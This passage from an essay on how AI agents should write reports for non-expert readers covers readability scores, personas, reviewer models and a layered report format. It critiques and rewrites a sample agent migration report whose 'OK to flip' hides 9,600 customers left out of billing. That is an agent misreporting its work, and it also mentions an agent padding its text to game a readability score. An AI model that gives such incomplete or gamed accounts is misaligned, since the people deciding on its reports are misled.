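Banning words worked badly. When mcp.directory banned "blast radius", an engineering term for how much a change could break, Claude wrote "impact surface" instead. A fixed list also can't include labels that Claude hasn't invented yet. For example, Claude began writing "IV" everywhere for "initialVerification", a term in one Reddit user's app. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do.

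Software could build a better list for each job by using the reader model's word matching to find identifiers that are new to the requester, then send the reply back and ask the agent to explain or replace them. Claude Code lets developers run a check when the model finishes and return the reply up to eight times in a row. Nobody seems to have measured how well word matching works on its own.

Asking for a simple style can lead an agent to explain things its readers already know. When mcp.directory told Claude only to "write simply", Claude explained what an API was in an article for software developers. The website got better results by asking it to define only non-obvious terms.

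Glossaries suit long documents that people return to, such as plans. In a short reply, they make the reader look up and down the page. The experiment by Shulman and colleagues also suggests that jargon stays hard to read even when it is defined. If the reader will see a name only once, a plain description is better than a name with a glossary entry.

Readability scores are tempting because they are numbers. mcp.directory recommends aiming for 60 to 70 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher means easier. The formula is:

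score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Consider two ways of telling the billing manager about switching back:

- "We can go back with R2." This has six words and seven syllables, so it scores 102.
- "We can go back by restoring last night's backup, which loses today's orders." This has 13 words and 19 syllables, so it scores 70.

The formula rates the useless sentence as much easier to read because it only counts words and syllables. Replacing "R2" with "Peter" wouldn't change the score. An agent that revises its reports to raise the score could therefore end up using more short labels. The score can help identify long sentences, but it doesn't measure whether the reader knows what a word refers to.

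Asking an agent to write as a persona has the same weakness. One user asked for a mixture of Simple English Wikipedia, Mister Rogers and Ernest Hemingway and was happy with the result. Such a prompt may well produce shorter sentences, but "We can go back with R2" is already short and plain but still unclear. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Zheng and colleagues (2024) in which personas in system prompts did not improve models' performance on other tasks.

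The most reliable fix mcp.directory found was to ask Claude which terms in its draft are undefined, and then ask for a rewrite. Anthropic describes a similar sequence of drafting, reviewing and refining. But if the review takes place in the same conversation as the work, the model still has the notes that explain labels such as "R2" and may not notice that the reader lacks them. The reviewer should see only the requester context and the draft, and pass its questions to a model that has the work record.

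### The billing report rewritten

Here is the original report again, which has 22 words:

> Migration done, v3-b green bar 2 flakes (pre-existing). Backfill ran skip-nulls, ~0.4% dropped, see notes §4. Rollback via R2. OK to flip.

The rewrite needs one fact that the original doesn't contain, which is what the two unreliable tests check. If they check whether invoices add up, the manager has a bigger problem than the missing customers. Suppose the work record shows that they check only the layout of a page. The report could then read:

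> I recommend waiting until tomorrow to switch over. The new system is missing 9,600 of your 2.4 million customers, because I left out everyone with no country on file. If you switch tonight, those customers will not get a bill. Switching back would take about three hours and lose every order since last night's backup. The automated tests passed, except two page layout tests that had already failed on and off before the move. You can check the numbers by comparing the customer totals in the two systems. Shall I add the missing customers tomorrow and tell you when you can switch?

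| New sentence | What it replaces | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "I recommend waiting…" | "OK to flip" | The manager asked whether to switch tonight, so the answer comes first. The old answer was also bad advice. |
| "The new system is missing…" | "Migration done", "skip-nulls, ~0.4% dropped" | The move wasn't complete. A count and a total show how many customers are missing, and "no country on file" explains why. |
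| "If you switch tonight…" | Nothing | The original never mentioned the consequence. |
| "Switching back would take…" | "Rollback via R2" | The manager needs the cost of going back and has no use for the label. |
| "The automated tests passed…" | "green bar 2 flakes (pre-existing)" | The manager can now see that the failures don't affect billing. |
| "You can check the numbers…" | "see notes §4" | The manager can check the totals without reading the agent's notes. |
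| "Shall I add…" | Nothing | The manager can approve the next step with one word. |

The name "v3-b" is gone because it makes no difference to the manager which configuration the agent used. "Backfill" has gone too.

The new report has 101 words, more than four times as many as the original, and takes about 20 seconds longer to read at 240 words a minute. A manager in a hurry could do without the sentences on the tests and on checking the numbers, which would leave 68 words.

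Changing a report's recommendation goes beyond editing. If a second model finds that the work record doesn't support a recommendation to go ahead, it should send the report back to the agent or show the manager that the advice and the evidence conflict. It should not quietly change the recommendation to a refusal or leave it in place. The rewriting instructions that Jiang and colleagues used don't cover this case.

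### When short is better

An extra 20 seconds of reading matters little for one important decision, but it adds up for someone who reads 50 updates a day. That person can read 50 22-word reports in less than five minutes, but needs 21 minutes if each report is 101 words. If most of the updates are routine, the longer form wastes about a quarter of an hour every day, and the reader may start skimming and miss an important one.

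The shorter report saves the reader 20 seconds, but that saving is lost if the reader has to ask what it means. If each question takes five minutes, short and long reports take the same time overall when one short report in 15 leads to a question. If questions are more frequent than that, the longer reports save time, even before counting any wrong decisions.

Unlike the manager, an engineer who has worked on the migration with the agent all week may already know what "v3-b" and "R2" mean, and explanations would only slow them down. They can reasonably ask for the short form, ideally by listing the terms they know. But even this engineer would have trouble with the original report, because knowing the terms doesn't correct "OK to flip".

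A layered report can serve the manager and the engineer together:

> I recommend not switching tonight, because 9,600 customers would not get a bill. I left them out when I copied the rest of the 2.4 million because they have no country on file (notes §4), but I can add them tomorrow. Switching back would mean restoring last night's backup (R2 in the notes), which would take about three hours and lose every order placed since that backup. For engineers, the config is v3-b, and the two flaky layout tests were also flaky before the move.

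The opening is 16 words long, shorter than the original report, and a manager can make the right decision from it alone. It would also fit a two-sentence limit, so a strict limit does no harm if the agent keeps the right two sentences. A manager who wants to switch anyway can read the details to see what going back would involve. The engineer gets the shorthand, with enough explanation to match it to the notes.

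Layers work only if the agent puts everything that could change the decision in the opening, even if that makes the opening longer. If the report had mentioned the missing customers only in the engineers' paragraph, the manager would have been no better off than the readers of the Columbia slide. For routine updates, the opening may be the whole message: "Last night's backup finished normally. You don't need to do anything."
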